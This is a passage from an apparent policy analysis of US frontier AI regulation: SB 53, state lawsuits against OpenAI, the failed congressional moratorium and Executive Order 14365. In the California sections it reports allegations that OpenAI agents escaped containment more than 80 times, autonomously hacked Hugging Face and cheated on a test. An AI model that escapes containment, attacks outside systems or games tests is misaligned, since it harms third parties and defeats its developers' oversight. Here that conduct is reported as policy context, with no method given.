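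Wiener's case is strong on coverage, because SB 1047 would have imposed duties before anything went wrong. Those duties might not have stopped the agents, since an auditor could have missed the software flaw too. Wiener was also running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right.

Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 after the veto and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two of the eight members of Congress who had urged the veto, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it. Khanna still prefers a federal body that would regulate how companies train their models.

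Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act in the Assembly, called the veto a mistake and compared the problem to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". Bores used security language here to argue for ordinary legislation, with audits and reports under public law, and did not call for secrecy or emergency powers.

### Prosecutors use older laws

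State attorneys general have used their existing powers to seek information from OpenAI. On August 3, Iowa's Brenna Bird, a Republican, led 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama's Steve Marshall, also a Republican, announced a subpoena to OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Neither state has a frontier AI law, so both relied on the general powers that attorneys general use against companies of every kind.

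California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law, according to his *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes that these investigations intensified just as companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

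On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. California still has to prove these allegations. In August, OpenAI had said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models.

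The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" practices include violations of other statutes, such a suit can also draw on SB 53, for instance its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The older law gives the state a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides only fines when a company violates its safety framework. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices as well as pay civil penalties.

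Bonta's suit is civilian oversight, because an elected official is pursuing a company in open court under a public statute. But he could have brought much the same case without SB 53. The investigations are therefore better evidence that the states kept their ordinary authority over AI companies than that the frontier laws work. They also came after the damage. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, when the outside investigators had already published the main facts.

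### The whistleblower amendments

Protection for insiders matters a great deal if the state learns of problems only from companies or insiders. Critics say legislators severely weakened this protection in the last days before SB 53 passed. Legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member who reported a danger. The final text limits that protection to employees in safety roles. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and many of them test models for dangerous behavior.

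The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies, called the narrower definition concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter of the bill, objected to the threshold for catastrophic risk. She said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem might cause that much damage.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said the sponsors took seriously AI companies' fears that a broad law would expose trade secrets and encourage unfair complaints, while trying to protect the public. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes. He called the law a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that break no law. The newspaper responded that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads have protected such people for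 years and also cover contractors.

Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press says the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred, unless they are predicting a catastrophe. But LawAI points out that any employee can report a violation of the law, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework, before anyone is hurt. Safety employees can also report a catastrophic danger in advance, and need only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for requiring companies to provide a secure way to raise concerns internally.

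LawAI nevertheless finds serious weaknesses. It is unclear exactly which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, and outside evaluators have no protection. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, though a dismissed employee can also sue for damages.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the limits on SB 53's whistleblower protections compound the limits on its incident reporting. If an OpenAI engineer had noticed the irregular activity in May and wanted to warn the state, the engineer could not have accused the company of hiding an incident, because on the state's reading it had none to report. An engineer outside the safety teams would have needed reason to believe that OpenAI had broken another duty in SB 53, such as a promise in its framework. A safety engineer could also have warned of a catastrophic danger,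 but only with reasonable cause to believe that it met the law's high threshold. A contractor would have had no protection under SB 53.

The public still does not know who asked for the changes, which legislators negotiated in private before voting on the bill in public. Wiener's office declined to name them, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with his staff. His office said he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. The same round of amendments added the exclusion for lawful federal activity, two months after the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. There is no evidence that the department requested the clause, although the timing invites suspicion.

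### The Carnegie study and other assessments

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on November 10, 2026, is the fullest study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer led a group of 13 writers from think tanks, universities and research organizations. For each component of the law, the study examines its purpose, how SB 53 handles it and the choices that officials still have to make. It is mainly a guide for the people who run the law and is not meant to establish whether companies have obeyed it.

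Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, because companies know most about their models. Public bodies then check what the companies say. Singer and his colleagues see this as an answer to a dilemma, since writing rules too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules.

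The study identifies early decisions that will shape oversight for years: which companies the law should cover, how much detail their frameworks should contain, and how officials should separate urgent incident reports from minor ones. It recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

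On this evidence, California has developed the "trust" part of its system more than the "verify" part. The state still depends mostly on what companies choose to send it. Its expertise is growing, since Michael Chen, one of the study's writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The study also has ties to industry. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has moved to OpenAI.

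Other assessments differ mainly over how much disclosure can achieve. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the law foundational but limited. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

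The summer's events gave both views some support. With disclosure requirements alone, the state did not receive a report on the Hugging Face attack. But a detailed rule written in 2025 could easily have failed to cover it too, since few legislators were then thinking about hundreds of agents cheating on a test.

### Newsom's order and the November plans

Newsom responded in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405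 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

The recommendations appeared on November 18, two days after Bonta filed his suit. As described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would turn a law about disclosure into one that regulates how companies build and run their models:

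- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.
- In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

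None of this is law. An executive order can direct state agencies, but imposing binding duties of this kind on companies would require legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to sign any bill. SB 53 also suggests caution, because legislators weakened it after the industry objected. OpenAI's support for a narrow amendment does not mean it would accept a power to switch off its models.

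California's proposals still matter to the securitization debate because they move some way toward the control over models that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought would require securitization, and came from a civilian agency that published its reasoning. The four expert advisers were two university professors, a former White House science official and a former White House technology official. The state consulted its emergency office, but no military or intelligence agency appears among the advisers. If the legislature adopted the plans, it would show that a state can claim strong powers over frontier AI through ordinary lawmaking.

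### New York in January 2027

The Department of Financial Services needs to have its new AI office running by January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The March amendment gave it nine months to prepare. Its experience regulating bank cybersecurity should help, though judging whether a model has deceived its developer is a different kind of work.

New York copied California's list of critical safety incidents, so its law has the same gap. If agents carried out an identical attack on January 2, the state would probably receive no report for the same reasons, despite its shorter 72-hour deadline. The new office can write rules, but that would help only partly because rules cannot change the definition in the statute. Employees have broader protection in New York. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the state's existing whistleblower law already covers reports of "a substantial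 and specific danger to the public health or safety", without requiring 50 victims.

### Oversight or disclosure

In its first year, SB 53 worked largely as a disclosure law, though calling it "mere disclosure" understates what California did. The law made safety promises public and legally binding, but it did not give officials a report on the Hugging Face attack or the power to stop the tests. Prosecutors, legislators holding hearings, and the governor responded, and all of them could act without SB 53. The regulator depended on them to investigate the first serious failure, so it is not yet doing that job itself.

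California's oversight system is still being built. The state has a frontier AI law, an office that is gaining expertise, laws on auditors and independent verification, and a detailed plan for filling the gaps, but it lacks a tested way to find violations. This supports a modest version of the claim that civilian oversight persisted, since civilians kept the authority to investigate and sue and were using it at the end of 2026. The failures are not evidence of securitization, because their known causes were bargaining with industry and narrow drafting. Security officials had no visible part in keeping the incident from the state.

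The California summary due in January 2027 will be the first official evidence of what companies have reported under SB 53. A count of zero could mean either that no incidents occurred or that the law's definition excluded most of those that did.

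## The failed moratorium in Congress

California could enforce SB 53 in 2026 only because Congress had failed twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In July, the Senate removed a moratorium from President Trump's tax and spending bill. In December, House leaders gave up on putting a similar ban in the annual defense bill. Preemption at first looked like a national security measure, because supporters of both attempts talked about China and the second attempt would have used a defense statute.

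### The House text

The moratorium began as subsection (c) of section 43201 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated May 11. It would have barred every state and local government, for ten years, from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old business systems with commercial AI and improve its cybersecurity.

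The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that ran "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision, a definition that could have covered a lender's traditional credit formula.

The draft exempted state laws that met certain conditions. A law's main purpose had to be to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. The law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a general law treated comparable software the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer protection statute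 would then fail the first condition, because it treats AI like any other product but was not written to help AI spread. A defender could answer that such a statute does not regulate AI at all, and Bullock notes that people disputed the ban's exact scope.

The committee approved the bill on May 14 by 29 to 24, along party lines, according to The National Law Review (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The first change probably protected few state laws, since most commercial AI products cross state lines. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the later text, which still joined the other conditions with "and".

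The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. That vote is poor evidence of what representatives thought about AI, because the moratorium was a small part of a bill about taxes, Medicaid and much else. But in California alone, the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 laws signed the year before and threatened 30 pending bills, according to The Markup (2025). It would also have blocked enforcement of SB 53, had that bill passed on schedule in September, because SB 53 imposes documentation duties specifically on AI models and enforces them with civil penalties.

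### A condition on broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd Rule requires every provision in such a bill to relate directly to the budget. A flat ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends money, and the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, thought it unlikely to survive.

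Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, linked the proposed ban on state AI rules to federal spending. On June 5, his committee proposed $500 million for AI infrastructure on the condition that states pause their AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. The Center for American Progress read this draft as a federal ban that still applied to states that refused the money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban to the grants more explicitly. The approved version used the term "temporary pause" for the ban, according to Axios (2025).

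Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text had a "built in backdoor" to the entire $42.45 billion program. In an analysis posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, she argued that the Commerce Department could withdraw money already promised to the states and attach the AI condition when it paid the money out again.

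If only the $500 million was at stake, as Cruz read the provision, an equal division came to $10 million per state, an offer California could easily have declined. If the whole program was at stake, as Cantwell read it, the amount was about $850 million per state, and the moratorium was close to the national ban that the House had passed.

### The five-year deal and the vote

The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republican senators among the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. At the end of June, Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz. Its text, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office), cut the moratorium to five years and gave general laws a separate exemption by changing "and" to "or". It listed laws on child online safety, child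 sexual abuse material, unfair business practices and the protection of a person's name, image or voice as examples of those that could survive.

Even those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The phrase was not defined, so companies could have argued in court that a child safety law was too burdensome. The compromise also partly confirmed Cantwell's fears about the money. A state that accepted any of the new funds and then enforced a forbidden AI law could have lost its earlier broadband grants, though a state that refused the new funds appears to have been safe.

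| Version | Length | States bound | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee draft, May 11 | 10 years | All | Laws that help AI spread and add no special burden |
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | All | The same, plus criminal penalties |
| Senate text, June | 10 years | Those taking broadband money; how much was disputed | Laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise | 5 years | Those taking the new $500 million | General laws, including those on child safety and likeness, without "undue" burden |

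More than 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations opposed the compromise, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, IAPP reported. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

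That night, Cruz told the Senate that the other side had backed out. He withdrew the compromise and suggested a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which would strike the whole provision, since many colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter", according to the Congressional Record (2025). Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate struck the moratorium 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

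The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike his own measure, and he said the compromise would have passed easily a few hours earlier. The Democrats and their independent allies had 47 votes, and the four Republican opponents would have brought the total to 51, enough to remove the moratorium. Without Blackburn the total would have been 50, and a tie defeats an amendment, as happened that same night in a vote on school vouchers. If the remaining senators had all voted with their parties, Blackburn's change of mind would have decided the outcome.

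### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. On November 17 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they hoped to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Trump endorsed the plan a day later. By December 2 Scalise had given up, saying that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed the idea, and that it was unclear what the text would have been.

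Congress treats much of AI policy as a defense matter, and a defense bill is a natural place for a security measure. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill. But this record also gives anyone with an AI proposal a reason to put it there, whatever its purpose. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and members are reluctant to vote it down. By Bullock's count, preemption would have needed at least seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster as a separate bill.

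The leaders' actions before and after they tried the defense bill suggest that they mainly wanted a must-pass bill to carry preemption. They had first used a tax bill. Trump told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", and after the attempt to use the defense bill failed, Scalise said that they were "looking at other places". According to PYMNTS, he also said that preemption was something "you have to build a separate coalition on", which implies that the members who support a defense bill did not see preemption as part of it. MeriTalk reported that Congress kept major AI and cybersecurity provisions in the final bill but left preemption out.

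Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an opponent of the proposal, told Quinlan that there was "really no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) attributes the attempt to a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief. Hawley likewise attributed the interest to "big tech and Silicon Valley", according to The Washington Stand. The leaders never published a text, so security duties for AI companies cannot be ruled out, but no one promoting the proposal is known to have promised any.

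### The reasons each side gave

Supporters mostly complained about conflicting state rules. Cruz's committee, in a summary quoted by GovTech, objected to letting any one state write the rules on AI for everyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that it was hard to see how to comply with 50 sets of regulations, according to PolitiFact (2025). Supporters usually presented China as a commercial rival. In the R Street Institute's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce*, Adam Thierer said that a moratorium would help American companies "invest and compete against China and the rest of the world".

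The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* gives a rough measure of how much of the case for the moratorium concerned security. Cruz's committee introduced the provision as one that "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race by spurring investment" and quoted eleven supporters, including manufacturers, retailers, startups and free-market groups. Six mentioned American leadership or competitiveness, and only one named China. None mentioned national security, weapons, espionage or the armed forces, and none was a defense or intelligence official. The committee chose these statements to win votes, so they show which arguments Cruz's staff thought would persuade Republicans.

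In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz applied the phrase "national security" to his committee's whole part of the bill, which also funded the Coast Guard. About the AI program, the release said only that it was optional and would not affect state laws that treat all technologies alike.

Testimony in the House leaned more toward security. Williams and Winters reported that many representatives at the May 2025 hearing on AI regulation asked about beating China. Frazier didn't make his constitutional argument from national security until September, two months after the Senate voted.

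Opponents talked about children, consumers and states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the House bill would stop her state from enforcing new protections against AI-generated child pornography, and called it "a federal overreach that strips states of our duty to protect children". The House had by then exempted criminal penalties, so her warning applied most strongly to civil laws. More than 260 state legislators and a large group of attorneys general wrote to Congress against the ban, and some called it "reckless". Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, made a similar case to conservative readers of Fox News.

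The alliance was unusually broad. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee listed 40 state attorneys general, the Heritage Foundation and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, among the opponents (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Blackburn and Cantwell held a joint event in June with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

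The release with that Democratic list of opponents also called part of the same budget bill "a fundamental threat to our national defense and a massive giveaway to China". That part dealt with selling radio frequencies that the government uses. Senators in this fight were therefore willing to describe a provision as a danger to the country's defense, but the clearest example concerned radio spectrum, not AI.

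### An incomplete securitizing move

Trump and Cruz made only part of a securitizing move, as the Copenhagen School defines it. They had the authority to declare a threat to the country's survival, they named a foreign rival, and they asked for a ban for which Bullock found no precedent. But they never said the country's survival was at stake. Trump's November post began with investment and economic growth and mentioned China only near the end.

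Cruz's speech before the July vote was his best chance to make the claim. He said that "Communist China" hated the compromise because it wanted to win the AI race. He then listed other opponents: Gavin Newsom, Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender and left-wing groups, and the mayor of Los Angeles. He offered no evidence that the Chinese government had taken any position on the compromise. A senator warning of a mortal danger would be unlikely to list it alongside a union leader, and the speech reads as a partisan complaint about a broken agreement.

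Someone who holds the wider view of securitization could answer that Cruz did not need to spell out the danger, because after years of talk about an AI race, mentioning China might have been enough to suggest defeat in war as well as lost sales. That is plausible, and it would make the vote a refusal of securitization. But Blackburn did not mention the danger from China. She said that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and digital likenesses, and that the states had passed them and should be free to continue. The Senate rejected Cruz's measure without deciding whether the race with China was a matter of survival.

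The episode is therefore better described as an incomplete move that never forced its audience to choose. Still, when legislators accept that an issue concerns survival, other interests are supposed to give way to it. In mid-2025, the interests of children, country musicians and state attorneys general instead prevailed over concern about a race with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would call this normal politics. The vote does not show how the Senate would respond to a direct claim, supported by classified evidence, that a particular model endangered the country.

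### Whether the vote concerned frontier AI

Hung reads the Senate's decision as a clear rejection of centralized authority over AI and a recognition that governing it may require many jurisdictions. A late-night vote on a deal that had just collapsed is weak evidence for that reading. The Senate never voted on section 43201(c) as the House wrote it, because Blackburn's amendment struck the broadband version. More importantly, senators were voting on a ban that covered nearly all state AI laws, and a senator could reject that ban while believing that only the federal government should oversee the most dangerous models.

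The evidence on senators' concerns supports this objection. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, gave her colleagues a detailed list of laws at risk. It covered election deepfakes, rent-setting software, algorithmic discrimination, consumer privacy, state agencies' use of AI, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices from imitation. It named no law on catastrophic risk. None was in force at the time, since SB 53 was still a bill and Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

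The compromise is even stronger evidence against securitization. Blackburn obtained explicit protection for laws on child safety and on people's names and voices, but not for laws on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A state that took the money would have had to stop enforcing a law like SB 53 for five years. Blackburn, one of the moratorium's leading opponents, was briefly willing to accept that, and she changed her mind out of concern for children, creators and conservatives.

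The Senate's 99 to 1 vote preserved the states' power over frontier developers as a side effect of protecting other laws, so it does not show that the Senate wanted states to oversee frontier AI. If the House text had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 in 2026, and neither New York nor Illinois could enforce its law when it takes effect in 2027. The broadband version would have restricted states less if Cruz was right about the money, because California could have turned down its share and kept its law.

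The breadth of the ban also makes its defeat weaker evidence about securitization. The survival of state laws would be strong evidence against the securitization claim if security officials had tried and failed to remove them, but the visible effort in 2025 came from Cruz, House leaders, the White House and business groups, most of whom wanted fewer rules for companies. A proposal to displace only frontier safety laws and give their work to a federal agency would have been a much better test of the Senate's views on frontier oversight. Neither attempt in 2025 offered senators that choice, but the first defeat made it more likely that a later attempt would. Bullock concluded that any new moratorium would probably need to include substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance. Trump, unable to get either form of the ban through Congress, turned to an executive order within days of the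 failed attempt to use the defense bill.

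## Executive action against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, deny money to states that have them, and look for existing federal law that overrides them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the signing, as saying "It is pass/fail versus China." Over the following year, the agencies did less than Trump had asked and mainly targeted state laws on discrimination and sexual images.

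### What each tool can do in law

The text in the Federal Register (2025) sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directs several agencies to act against state laws that conflict with this policy.

The executive order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. A judge will not strike down a state law for that conflict alone, so the task force needs a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and it leaves room for other grounds. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom noted in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and are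 likely to be long and complex.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must at least identify laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure clause could cover SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information, if officials argued that those requirements violate the First Amendment. Companies would still have to obey a listed law, but the state could lose federal money.

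That money comes from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. The order covers only "non-deployment funds", the part left over after states pay for internet connections. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) puts the total at nearly $21 billion. An equal split would be about $420 million per state, compared with $10 million under Cruz's reading of his own proposal.

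The larger threat has a weaker legal basis, because Congress never approved the condition and the Senate had voted to remove a similar one. Conditions on federal grants must also relate to the grant's purpose. A commentator quoted on longform.social expected the most interesting legal question to be how the Commerce Department would explain that relationship. Trump's lawyers evidently saw the problem, since the order tells the department to describe how differing state AI rules undermine broadband projects. But a California rule about reporting AI incidents seems unlikely to prevent companies from laying cable there.

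The order also asks every agency to consider placing conditions on its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already advised agencies to take a state's AI rules into account when awarding discretionary AI funding.

The executive order also gives tasks to two independent commissions. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's tools, this one could threaten the frontier laws most, because they mostly require reporting and disclosure. But the FCC can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, which created it to regulate communications and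 has passed no statute putting it in charge of AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. A policy statement sets out how an agency interprets a statute, but courts do not have to agree with the interpretation.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI apply only to the preemption bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but the order's sections on lawsuits and funding do not require it to spare those laws.

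### From the leaked draft to the signed order

An earlier version, dated November 19, went much further in criticizing frontier safety laws. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the White House appeared to pause the draft after it leaked, while Congress tried again to pass a moratorium. The LessWrong post *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces the text, but its poster transcribed the document with ChatGPT, so the wording may contain small errors.

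| | Draft of November 19 | Order of December 11 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it criticizes | California's frontier law, though not by name, and Colorado's discrimination law | Colorado's only |
| Case for urgency | "Our national security demands that we win this race" | "a race with adversaries for supremacy" |
| Laws open to challenge by the task force | State AI laws in general | State AI laws that conflict with the order's policy |
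| Laws that put broadband money at risk | Any on the Commerce list | "Onerous" ones on the Commerce list |
| Exceptions in the bill for Congress | None | Child safety, data centers, state use of AI |

The draft described SB 53 as a burdensome law resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The drafters blamed such laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", or spreading alarm to get rules that favor them. Someone trying to move frontier AI into the hands of security officials would probably argue that the danger is real and too serious to leave to California. The drafters did appeal to national security, but they were concerned about losing a race with other countries. They treated the danger from the models themselves as a pretext for regulation.

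The White House has not explained why it removed the passage on California. SB 53 could still be challenged, because the clause about unconstitutional disclosure requirements is the same in both versions. But with the passage removed, the president publicly singled out a law on discrimination and none on catastrophic risk.

The people involved also worked mostly on technology and economic policy. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had a role in most of the agency work described in the draft. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* (Jacobine, 2025) reposted a Transformer article, which found that the draft's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one a venture capital firm had published. The signed order requires the task force to consult Sacks and the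 president's advisers on science, economics and law. It does not mention the national security adviser, the Defense Department or any intelligence agency.

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* lists the task force's members as representatives of the Justice Department's leadership, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The list does not include the National Security Division, although the attorney general may appoint more members.

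### The lawsuit against Colorado

The task force was created on January 9, 2026, one day before its deadline. Three months later, the Justice Department intervened in another party's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

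The Colorado law, SB24-205, was passed in 2024 and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination, in which software used for decisions such as hiring or lending disadvantages people because of characteristics like race or sex. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression.

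On April 24, the Justice Department made a different argument, based on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but exempted systems that discriminate to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026). According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department contended that the state was both compelling and authorizing discrimination.

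This theory does not work against SB 53, which imposes no duties concerning race or sex. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint did not mention possible effects on other states. That argument would have been the easiest to reuse against SB 53. A victory in Colorado would therefore have given federal lawyers little help against California.

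In the press release, Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate of the Civil Division said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". Shumate used the language of security, but the Colorado statute was about mortgages, school admissions and job applications. The legal argument, made in a civilian court, relied on the equal protection clause and did not depend on any threat to the country's survival.

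Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department stepped in. Jung, in his commentary for WLF, credits the task force with its first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later. Jenner & Block describes a narrower commitment, in which Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. Because the state had agreed to wait, the pause does not show that a judge accepted either xAI's argument or the department's. It is also unclear how much the task force contributed, since the department's press release did not mention it.

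In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it probably did not change their minds on its own. They had been trying to amend or delay the act before xAI sued, and Jenner & Block describes Weiser as already skeptical of it. Federal pressure was most effective against a law that state officials already had doubts about.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

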